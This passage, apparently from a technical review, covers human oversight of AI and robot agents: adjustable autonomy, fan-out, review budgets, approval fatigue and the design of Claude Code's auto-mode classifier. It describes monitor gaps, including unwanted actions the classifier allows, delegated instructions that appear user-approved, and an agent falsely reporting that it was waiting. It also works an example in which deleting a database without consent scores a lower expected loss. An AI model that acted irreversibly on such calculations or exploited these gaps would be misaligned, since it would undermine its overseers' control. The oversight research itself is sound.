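When someone answers, the agent's reward is the expected quality of that decision. P(t) gives the probability of an answer in each interval. A standard algorithm then works backwards from the possible outcomes to find the best action in every state. Under one resulting policy, the agent asks the user, waits, and postpones the meeting by 15 minutes if the user still hasn't answered. The reward for meetings also includes an infinite penalty for a fourth postponement, which rules out a repeat of the earlier string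 of almost 50.

The table shows how much the choice mattered for a user who stayed in one place. The figures are expected utilities on the model's own scale.

| Situation | Decide at once | Ask and wait | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, active participant away from department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
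| Large meeting, passive participant in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, passive participant away from department | 14.6 | −200,000 trillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The implausibly large losses come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so only their ranking is informative. Asking and waiting indefinitely is always worst. For a passive participant who is far from a large meeting, asking with a time limit is no better than deciding at once.

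As the penalty for postponing a meeting increased, Friday's policy first asked the user in more states and then in fewer. The user's judgement is most useful when the penalty is moderate, because Friday can postpone with little risk when the penalty is small and can confidently rule it out when the penalty is very large.

Users could also forbid or require particular actions, for example by banning any rescheduling into the lunch hour. The algorithm gave these constraints priority over expected utility. In one test, ten constraints from different users together ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut the time needed to compute a policy by 28%.

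### What the deployment showed

Ten people used the Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings postponed or cancelled, and for most of them the Friday agent made at least half of those changes without asking. Agents chose the presenter in five of seven auctions for research talks. People decided the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

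After the MDP replaced the learned rules, the agents never repeated any of the four kinds of serious mistake. Their remaining errors were mostly about as minor as asking a few minutes too early. These results are encouraging, but they come from a before-and-after comparison in a group that included the system's designers, with no measure of what the best decisions would have been. Some users also changed their behavior, arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

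An MDP was not always necessary. The auctions had similar penalties and response patterns each time, so Scerri and colleagues replaced the general program with three lines of code that waited for a person and then decided. On three recorded auctions, the two versions closed the bidding at similar times. But in simulations with randomly chosen decision-makers and penalties, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. Longer strategies were most useful when the harm from waiting was neither negligible nor quickly severe.

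### Deadlines, disagreements and interruptions

The Electric Elves divided time into steps and assumed that a user who answered was right. Both are problems in an emergency. With long steps, an agent can miss the moment when it should take back control, and very short steps create too many states to compute. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) instead calculates the value of each action as a continuous function of the time left. It also adds an action, of uncertain duration, for resolving a disagreement between the person and the agents.

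In one example, six agents control fire engines and must agree with a human commander on where to send them. The commander should keep the decision until 3.6 seconds before the deadline and then pass it to the agents, who decide faster but make worse choices on average. If the agents have decided and the commander disagrees, the agents should try to resolve the disagreement only if at least 14.8 seconds remain. Otherwise they should carry out their decision.

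Schurr and colleagues then ran a disaster simulation in which the agents objected to the commander's decision. Following the calculated policy saved more buildings than always accepting the decision or always rejecting it, but the advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. A simulated human played the commander, and the researchers assumed that half of the agents' objections were useful, so the experiment tests the policy's timing, not how well people and agents resolve disagreements.

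Mirsky and colleagues note that researchers have also extended these strategies to interruptible actions, which an agent can abandon before they finish. A maintenance agent would use this to withdraw a request when a test resolves the question first. But if the supervisor has already spent three minutes reviewing the request, withdrawing it wastes that time.

### Sliding autonomy in a robot assembly team

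Robot teams raise a further difficulty because a person often takes over a robot's movements as well as its decisions. Sliding autonomy is adjustable autonomy in which control can move back and forth between a person and a robot during a task. Sellner, Heger and colleagues tested it in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (2006) with three robots that built a square frame from four beams. One robot carried the cameras, a crane held each corner steady and a third robot inserted the beams. None could do the job alone, so a delay to one could easily stop the others.

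The team decided whether to ask for help by comparing how long the task would take if the robots or the person made the next attempt. For the robots, the estimate was:

Expected time = P(success) × time for a success + P(failure) × (time for a failure + expected time from there)

The calculation for the person had the same form. Both calculations used records of earlier attempts and changed with each failure, because a robot that had just failed was more likely to fail again.

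To keep the team coordinated, Sellner and colleagues separated doing a task from monitoring it. When a person steered the crane to a corner, the camera robot kept watching and recognised when the crane was in place. The third robot could then bring the beam without waiting for anyone to announce that the task was done. This worked as long as the person roughly followed the plan, but the team lost coordination if the person undid earlier work or did tasks in a different order.

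The experiment compared full autonomy, full remote control, and two forms of sliding autonomy, one in which the person helped only when asked and one in which they could also step in at any time. The robots alone completed 75% of their 24 attempts at one side of the square, and people using remote control completed 96% of theirs. Successful attempts took 729 to 911 seconds on average under remote control and 437 to 492 seconds in the other three modes. Sliding autonomy was about as fast as full autonomy, and success generally rose with human involvement.

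For one of the two operators, though, helping only when asked did not improve the success rate. The robots could ask about a failure only if they detected it. Both operators were members of the project, because novices were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training. The results therefore show how much skilled operators can help, but not how well a newly assigned supervisor would do.

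The robots could not account for how busy the person was and could ask for help with several tasks at once. Declining was also hard, because if the person handed a task back, the system repeated the same calculation and usually returned the task immediately.

### Two interventions in the Subterranean Challenge

In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency, robot teams searched unknown tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks and mobile phones. Each team had one human supervisor. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how the team's supervisor gradually stopped telling each robot where to go and instead assigned tasks that the robots carried out by themselves.

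The third-placed team, MARBLE, recorded its supervisor's interventions in more detail. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that the supervisor took over a robot five times during the 60-minute final, not counting the launch of the four robots. Two of these interventions made a substantial difference, together leading to eight of the 18 objects for which the team scored. In one, the supervisor spent four minutes steering a robot through a narrow cave passage, and in the other, almost ten minutes steering a different robot through fog.

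Biggie and Heckman, in *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that the robot had avoided the passage because it might get stuck. The supervisor accepted that risk and judged, in the fog, that there might be a large area beyond the passage. The robot's software could not take that possibility into account. The two interventions took 14 of the 60 minutes and significantly enlarged the explored area. Nobody ran the same course without them, so the exact gain is unknown.

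The supervisor could spend ten minutes on one robot because the others didn't need its results to continue exploring. In the assembly team, a ten-minute pause by the camera robot would have stopped all the work. But even in the tunnels, the supervisor had so much else to do that they missed three objects that appeared in the information they received. They also spent more than three minutes trying to steer a robot down some stairs, but failed because the radio connection kept dropping out.

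### Applying the strategies to software agents

The same comparison applies to software agents, but the resources used by waiting can be very different. *The Agent Board* (2026) compares three ways for an agent to wait. The agent can keep checking for an answer, but each check takes a turn of the language model and adds to the history that the next turn has to process. It can pause inside a tool call, but the surrounding software usually times out after some minutes. Or it can post its request on a shared board and shut down until another program wakes it, which takes two turns however long the person needs.

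An idle software agent may therefore cost far less than an idle person. If a minute of a teammate's time is worth a tenth as much as a minute of the supervisor's, the longest acceptable wait in the file-format example rises from 1.84 to 18.4 minutes. The delay to the job itself may also matter little. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 66% of the surveyed deployments allowed response times of minutes or longer. A company still has to account for any people or deadlines that depend on the result.

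It is less certain that agents can reorder their own work. The *AsyncTool* benchmark (2026) tests whether agents can switch to another task while waiting for a tool and then return to the first. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) notes that developers trained language models on turn-based interaction, and finds that models cannot yet reliably adapt themselves to working asynchronously. A separate scheduling program may be a safer way to keep the maintenance team busy.

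An agent that takes a decision back from a person runs a greater risk when the action is irreversible. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being right to delete a database that would take 1,000 minutes to rebuild. Deleting it without asking would lose 500 minutes on average. If the supervisor is away for five hours and two teammates sit idle, waiting would lose 600 minutes before any review, counting both teammates' idle time in full, so deletion has the lower expected loss under the formula. This result depends on the estimate of 1,000 minutes, which would be far too low if the database had no backup. A team can avoid relying on such estimates by forbidding the agent to delete the database without consent and having it do something else if no one answers.

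When an action is reversible, the agent can act first and let the user reverse the decision later, as Scerri and colleagues suggested. The maintenance agent could choose a file format provisionally, and its teammates could carry on while the supervisor reviews the choice. Since the agent is right half the time, about half of the teammates' work during the review would be wasted, compared with all of their time if they waited. If undoing the choice is quick, the longest acceptable wait doubles to about 3.7 minutes.

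The transfer-of-control model has to change to account for permissions. Its strategies assume that everyone who might receive control is able to make the decision, and the agent is usually one of them. An agent that lacks permission to change a customer's data doesn't gain it because the supervisor is slow to answer. The agent therefore can't use strategies that end with it deciding, and can only keep waiting, ask someone else with authority or rearrange the work. The Electric Elves' constraints could express such a ban, but they applied to a small set of known states and actions. A software agent can write a command whose effects nobody has modelled, so the permission check has to examine what the command would do.

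Mirsky and colleagues also say that modern versions must model uncertain tool outcomes and human availability. Availability depends partly on the team's behaviour. Scerri and colleagues planned each decision separately, but they recognised that passing many decisions to one user makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely. If all eight maintenance agents estimate the supervisor's response time from a quiet morning and then ask at once, most of them will wait much longer than they expected.

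## How many agents one person can supervise

An agent that asks for help waits longer when more agents share its supervisor. Fan-out is the number of agents one person can supervise at once. The measure comes from robotics, where researchers wanted to know how many more machines one person could supervise if the machines were more autonomous.

### The fan-out equation

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work while its user ignores it. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, used two further quantities. Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after an instruction, until it stops or the user gives it another one. Interaction time is how long the user needs to deal with one robot. The equation is:

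Fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time can be longer than neglect time because a robot may keep working while the user attends to it. Activity time equals O × interaction time + neglect time, where O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is working. A car moves nearly all the time its driver is steering, so O is close to 1, but its neglect time is close to zero. Its activity time is therefore about the same as its interaction time, and a person can drive only one car. A factory robot does nothing while someone spends a day setting it up, but it may then run for months, so one person can look after many.

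Each agent in the maintenance team proposes 100 actions in a 480-minute day, or one every 4.8 minutes. If the supervisor spends 4 minutes reviewing each action, the fan-out is 4.8/4, or 1.2 agents. If the supervisor reviews only 15% of actions, each agent needs a review every 32 minutes, and the fan-out rises to 32/4, or eight agents. The increase comes entirely from leaving 85% of actions unreviewed, not from any improvement in the agents.

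### The maze experiments

Olsen and Wood couldn't time the interactions directly, because most of the work happens in the user's head. The user has to notice which robot needs attention, recall what it was doing and work out a solution before entering a command. So they divided measured activity time by measured fan-out and called the result "interaction effort". If the equation is right, this figure should be the same for all robots with the same interface, however capable the robots are.

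In the main experiments, groups of eight people raced to find ten targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots, and the fastest won cash prizes. Fan-out was the average number of robots moving at any moment. Simple robots stopped at the first obstacle, bouncing robots tried to get around it, and planning robots worked out a route through the area they could sense.

| Robot | Share of maze blocked | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
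|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

Fan-out varied sixfold, while interaction effort did not differ statistically significantly between robots. This supports the equation, although a test with only eight people per race could miss a difference. Interaction effort rose by 25% to 46% when a smaller screen forced people to scroll, so the measure also rises when the interface is worse.

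The equation fitted less well in a test that varied the robots' speed. The fastest simple robots stopped so often that people couldn't keep even one running constantly, and interaction effort was 20% higher than with the slowest. With bouncing robots, interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53 as fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6, probably because people had fewer robots to monitor. Interaction time therefore depends partly on team size. A company that measures interaction time while its supervisor handles two agents will probably overestimate how many more that person could handle.

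### Waiting, switching and misjudged autonomy

With eight agents, the maintenance supervisor has no spare time, and requests don't arrive at convenient intervals. If requests arrive at random and the agents do other work while they wait, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a four-minute review begins.

| Agents | Share of supervisor's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
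| 4 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 75% | 6 minutes |
| 7 | 87.5% | 14 minutes |
| 8 | 100% | Keeps growing |

In the file-format example, teammates with other work to do could wait up to 11.34 minutes for an answer. With six agents, an answer would take ten minutes on average, six of waiting and four of review. With seven, the average would exceed the limit. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, similarly reports evidence from simulations that people may supervise more effectively when they work below their maximum capacity.

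Switching between agents also takes time. If the supervisor needs a minute to recall what an agent was doing, each review takes five minutes instead of four. The supervisor can then review 96 actions a day, enough for 6.4 agents at the 15% rate.

People may not notice when they have too many agents. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) asked 16 people to collect tokens from a building with teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. Participants gained a point for each token and lost a point for each robot still inside after eight minutes. Scores were highest with four to six robots. People with eight could have left two idle, but only three people did. Many of the others sent in more robots than they could manage and failed to get them all out in time.

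Supervisors can also misjudge how long an agent can work alone. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of neglect time: how long a robot can actually operate by itself, and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. In their study, the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out. Olsen and Wood had encountered the same problem when they tried to measure neglect time without users, because real users often redirected robots early or gave them only short journeys.

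Either kind of misjudgement can halve the maintenance team's fan-out. A supervisor who checks each agent every 16 minutes, when it could have worked unattended for 32, has time for only four agents. If the supervisor returns every 64 minutes but each agent stops after 32, all eight agents are idle half the time, which is equivalent to having four at work. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) adds that the older models assume a person deals with one agent at a time. They may therefore underestimate how many agents a person can supervise by giving several the same instruction at once.

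Activity time is harder to measure for software agents. Olsen and Wood's robots always got closer to their goals when they moved, but a software agent can look busy without making progress. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe one that sent a question to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. They used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and its visible symptom appeared after a median gap of a further 67% of the run. Many companies allow little neglect time. The paper cites the *Measuring Agents in Production* survey, in which 68% of deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

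### Choosing whom to help next

When several agents need help at once, the supervisor has to choose between them. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem with simulated delivery robots in a city. Each robot travels through a series of waypoints and, if it gets stuck, stays there until a human operator takes over. An operator can also help a robot that isn't stuck. Each robot incurs a penalty at every step until it reaches its goal, and the penalty is higher while it is stuck.

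An exact solution quickly becomes impractical as the number of robots grows. A robot with seven waypoints has 15 possible states, since it can be working or stuck at each waypoint, or finished. Eight such robots have about 2.6 billion combinations of states. Dahiya and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a restless bandit, in which a decision-maker can attend to only a few processes at a time while all of them keep changing. An unattended robot might reach its next waypoint or get stuck.

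The Whittle index makes the problem manageable because it can be computed for each robot separately. If operators charged a fee for each step of help, helping a robot would be worthwhile only when the fee was low enough. The robot's Whittle index is the fee at which helping it and leaving it alone are equally good. At each step, the available operators go to the robots with the highest positive indices.

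A maintenance agent stuck on a minor task might have an index of 2, while one about to start a risky database change might have an index of 5. The supervisor should help the second agent first, even though only the first has stopped.

The index makes sense only if raising the fee never turns a robot that should be left alone into one that should get help. Dahiya and colleagues derive conditions that guarantee this and are easy to check separately for each robot. The conditions are stricter than necessary. In the hardest of three sets of 1,000 random examples, 940 had the required property but only 452 met the conditions.

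In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, following the index kept costs within 1.13 times those of the optimal policy. In larger simulations with up to 25 robots, it did better than all the simpler rules, including planning one or two steps ahead. Sending operators only to stuck robots did worst. With nine robots and three operators, the system could choose in under two microseconds once it had calculated the indices, while planning two steps ahead took about a minute.

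The simulations assume that each robot's chances of success are known and that the system can detect when a robot is stuck. An agent that has made a mistake without noticing would appear to be working normally. The simulated robots also don't affect each other. A maintenance agent can keep its teammates waiting, so its index would have to include their lost time. Crandall and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that a calculated schedule should guide the supervisor rather than dictate whom to help, because small changes in the situation can make the model behind the schedule inaccurate.

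### The price of a request

Fees can also help agents decide which actions to escalate when the supervisor can't review them all. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same threshold as the one given earlier, h − r/e, where h is the chance that the result is right after review, r the loss from a review and e the loss from an error. This assumes that every worthwhile request can get a review. If the team has only a fixed number of reviews, it can add a price λ to each request, just high enough to keep requests within the budget. An agent should then escalate if its chance of being right, p, satisfies:

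p < h − (r + λ)/e

The price is zero when the supervisor has spare capacity, and otherwise it lowers the threshold. Suppose that on a busy day, 200 of the maintenance team's actions fall below the usual 75% threshold, but the supervisor can review only 120. If the 120th most doubtful action is 65% likely to be right, the price must be 1.6 minutes, because 1 − (4 + 1.6)/16 = 65%. The other 80 actions go ahead without review, although reviewing them would have saved more time than it took.

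The price has much less effect when mistakes take a long time to repair. For the payments function, where a repair takes 160 minutes, a price of 1.6 minutes lowers the threshold only from 97.5% to 96.5%. A team with a fixed budget should therefore choose which actions to review by their expected repair time, rather than by its agents' confidence alone. An ordinary action with a 60% chance of being right has an expected repair time of 6.4 minutes, while a payments action with a 95% chance has one of 8 minutes and should be reviewed first.

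*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) chooses thresholds for a fixed review budget, then varies the budget to find the value of more reviewing. In the busy-day example, one more four-minute review would save 5.6 minutes of repairs. The paper also shows that when a system classifies cases as positive or negative, the most useful cases to review are those with a probability of being positive near 50%. The system can reject very unlikely cases without review. Similarly, a maintenance agent that is almost certain an action is wrong should drop it instead of asking.

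### Setting thresholds from a target rate

A team can keep requests within its budget without calculating the price. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) sets its thresholds to meet a target escalation rate. In this system, a small language model operates a computer and hands difficult tasks to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, rather than to a person.

LEASH records the small model's internal activity on practice tasks. On a new task, it calculates an uncertainty score from how much closer the model's activity is to past failures than to past successes. It does this before the model starts and after every action, and hands over the task as soon as a score exceeds the relevant threshold.

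LEASH sets each threshold at a quantile of the practice scores, so that a chosen share of them exceed it. If the overall target is 15% and LEASH should hand over 5% of tasks at the start, it must hand over about 10.5% of the remaining tasks later, since 5% + 95% × 10.5% ≈ 15%. For the later threshold, it uses the highest score from each practice task, because a single high score is enough to trigger a handover. The scores must rank tasks correctly, but they don't need to be accurate probabilities.

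Wang and colleagues tested LEASH with four small models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Opus 5 succeeded on 72.9% of the tasks when it did all of them itself.

| Small model | Success alone | Share handed over | Success with random handovers | Success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 45.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
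| Nemotron-3 | 45.0% | 43.1% | 55.4% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 51.1% | 63.3% | 69.9% |

With Qwen3.5, LEASH was about as successful as using Opus 5 for everything and cost 19% less. Better selection explains only part of its advantage over random handovers. The small model also continues monitoring after a handover and can make the stronger model reconsider an action. Without this monitoring, the success rate with Qwen3.5 was 67.9%, about six percentage points above random handovers instead of twelve.

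The same method could set thresholds for a human supervisor, but the targets would have to be much lower. LEASH handed over between 43% and 64% of tasks, while the maintenance supervisor can review only 15% of actions. A quantile also controls the average rate of requests, not how many arrive at once. If the work becomes harder than the practice tasks, more scores will exceed the threshold and the queue will grow. The score also estimates how likely the small model is to fail, not how much the stronger one would help, so some of the tasks handed over may be ones that neither can do.

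### The minimum review share

The budget may be too small for the quality a company wants. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates how much review a target requires from three quantities:

- Raw competence, s, is how often the agents are right before anyone corrects them.
- The catch rate, c, is the share of errors that the reviewer corrects among those they see.
- Corrected quality is how often the delivered result is right after review.

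If the supervisor reviews a random share k of the actions, they see the same share of the errors and correct a fraction c of them. Corrected quality is therefore s + (1 − s) × k × c. Setting this equal to the target and solving for k gives:

Minimum review share = (target − s) / ((1 − s) × c)

Suppose the maintenance company wants 93% of actions to be right. With a raw competence of 90% and a catch rate of 80%, the supervisor would have to review at least 0.03/(0.10 × 0.80), or 37.5%, of actions. That is 300 actions a day, but the supervisor has time for only 120. Reviewing every action would raise quality only to 98%, because a fifth of the errors would still get through.

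The supervisor can still reach the target by choosing the right 120 actions. The table compares a random 15% with a selection containing 60% of the errors and one containing only 10%.

| | Random selection | Good selection | Poor selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 120 reviewed actions | 12 | 48 | 8 |
| Errors corrected | 9.6 | 38.4 | 6.4 |
| Errors left among all 800 actions | 70.4 | 41.6 | 73.6 |
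| Corrected quality | 91.2% | 94.8% | 90.8% |

All three involve the same amount of work, so the difference comes entirely from selection. The calculation assumes a constant 80% catch rate, although reviewers may become less careful as requests accumulate.

Azevedo's formula gives the share of errors that must reach the reviewer, which equals the share of outputs only if review is random. In Azevedo's example, the target is 80%, raw competence is 55% and the catch rate is 65%, so at least 85% of errors must reach the reviewer. Azevedo concludes that the reviewer must check at least 85% of outputs however the work is allocated, which is too strong. Since 45% of outputs are wrong, a perfect selection rule would need to send only about 38% of outputs for review. In the maintenance team, 37.5% of the errors, or 30 of the 80, must reach the reviewer. A selection rule meets the target if at least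 a quarter of the 120 actions it picks are wrong, compared with a tenth of actions overall.

Selection fails when the risk scores miss errors. If agents are confident in most of their errors, as the agent that relied on a misleading text search was, the supervisor will spend the day reviewing harmless actions that the agents doubted, and may catch fewer errors than with a random selection. The supervisor can't see this from the reviews, because the missed errors are in actions nobody reviewed. The team can detect the problem by using a few of its 120 reviews to check actions chosen at random from those with low risk scores.

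### Why equally accurate systems need different amounts of review

A team choosing between AI systems should therefore consider how well each one identifies its own mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and rated its confidence as a percentage. The study modeled a deployment in which answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician.

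The study used half of the questions to set each system's threshold and the other half to test it. The target was 76% correct after review. To pass, a system's results had to support that figure with 95% confidence, so Chatrath and colleagues set the thresholds to achieve an estimated 81% on the first half.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 60.1% | 68.1% |
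| Share sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated share correct after review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The second row shows AUROC, which would be 50% if confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. Sonnet 5 was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.4, but its confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong, so it could answer more questions without review. If the study had selected questions for review at random, both systems would have needed review on about 48% of them to reach the 81% estimate. If each agent proposes 100 actions a day, a supervisor with time for 120 reviews a day could handle four agents at Sonnet 5's review rate and three at GPT-5.4's.

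No clinician reviewed the answers. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct, which may be too optimistic if the cases sent for review are unusually hard. Sonnet 5 would still have passed if this figure were 67.7%, while GPT-5.4 would have needed 80.5%. Under this assumption, no threshold could raise any system's result above 90%, and at a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its answers for review.

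Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well a system recognised its mistakes (−0.12). Better recognition also didn't always mean less review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen was better at recognising its mistakes, but it needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax.

This happened because systems tend to repeat a few confidence values, and a threshold must send all answers with the same value to review or none of them. Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave an estimated 87.4% correct, far more than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different values and could meet the target only by sending every answer for review. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets. A team could also send a random portion of the answers that share a value for review, which would allow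 review rates between those the thresholds permit.

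## Approval fatigue and automated checking

The calculations for the maintenance team assume a constant catch rate of 80%. However, people may become less careful as requests accumulate, which is usually called approval fatigue. If so, a team that asks for approval more often could let more dangerous actions through than a team that asks less often.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to work out when extra requests do harm. The reviewer's reliability, r, is their chance of stopping a dangerous action that reaches them. It depends only on ℓ, the request's place in the sequence:

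r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of requests the person can handle before tiring. Up to that point, they stop every dangerous action. Each further request lowers their reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. If C is 25, for example, reliability is 80% at the 35th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. C does not limit how many requests the person can review in a working day, so they can exceed it by clicking faster.

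Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Fixed rules or a language model gave each action a risk score, and the system escalated every action that scored above a threshold. A dangerous action could get through because its score was too low or because a tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold makes the first failure rarer and the second more common.

| Requests before tiring | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the system escalates everything |
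|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The harm comes from the order of the requests. In the model, a harmless request can affect only later reviews. If the reviewer could review the riskiest actions first, adding harmless ones at the end would do no damage, and escalating everything would be at least as safe as any other policy. Supervisors can rarely review in that order, because agents propose actions as they work and may have to wait for an answer.

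Suppose the maintenance supervisor tires in the same way after 120 requests. If the agents escalate all 800 daily actions, the supervisor catches only about 27 of the 80 errors. If they escalate only the 120 actions in the earlier good selection, the supervisor catches all 48 errors it contains. But a random 120 would contain only 12 errors, so asking less often helps only if the agents choose well which actions to escalate.

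Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to real reviewers, so the finding that escalating everything is worse than escalating less assumes that people tire in this way. The 64% to 72% range also depends on the actions in the test. Turan labelled them by hand, deliberately included many hard cases, and judged 83 of the 125 to need approval or blocking. A team in which one action in ten is wrong would probably do best with a much lower rate. The labels are also debatable. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, their majority view matched Turan's label for 74% of the actions.

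### People and software judging the same commands

A study that Anthropic published in August 2026 measured how people respond to approval requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. As they worked, Claude Code asked them to approve its actions. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring.

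Anthropic compared their decisions with those of auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, on the same commands. The reported totals imply this breakdown.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

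Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the command's timing was randomized, some of the decline could be because the testers who reached 50 prompts were different, for example more likely to click through quickly.

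The low starting point matters more than the decline. Turan's reviewer stops everything when fresh, but these testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts or more breaks might keep their catch rate from falling from 17% to 5%, but they would still be unreliable reviewers. If the maintenance supervisor caught only 17% of the errors in the good selection, they would correct 8 errors a day instead of 38, and corrected quality would be 91.0% instead of 94.8%. A four-minute review should catch more than a glance at a prompt, but a company can't know how much more without measuring its supervisor's catch rate.

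The dangerous command in the study was rare and unexpected, which is realistic. The study is good evidence of how people treat routine prompts when they have little to lose, but much weaker evidence of how an engineer would protect a database that they would have to rebuild. The testers were working outside their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The study also had no comparison group of experts with the time and instructions to examine each command, so it cannot show how well careful review works. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

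A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this study, but it would also have blocked useful work. Auto mode is useful only if it also allows most harmless actions.

### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an action can go ahead in one of three ways:

1. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions covered by the user's standing permissions. It ignores any permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
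2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them later.
3. It sends everything else, including most commands and requests to start other agents, to a classifier. This is a separate language model that allows or blocks the action.

The classifier first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If that answer is to block, it reasons step by step over the same information before making a final decision. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

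| | First answer only | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unwanted actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more actions the classifier should block. At the 0.4% rate, auto mode would block about three of the maintenance team's 720 sound actions a day. The 17% figure is less certain because it represents only nine of the 52 cases.

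When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. A false alarm therefore usually takes one more attempt by the agent and none of the user's time. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval, or stops if it is running without a user.

A person becomes involved mainly when the agent keeps proposing actions that the classifier rejects, rather than whenever the agent is unsure. If the classifier allows a harmful action, no disagreement brings it to a person's attention.

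The classifier also receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, including both kinds of information made the classifier worse at catching unwanted actions. But if a user asks an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent looks through a list and cancels job 123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that number in the list or made it up.

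Delegation creates another gap because an agent that receives a subtask from another agent treats the instruction as a user's request, so anything the first agent asks for appears to have the user's permission. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the second agent starts, while the original request is still available for comparison. It also reviews the second agent's actions when that agent returns its work, but can then only attach a warning.

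Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes and whether code would be sent to a public destination. Auto mode has also spread quickly. By November 2026, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Limits that the user never stated

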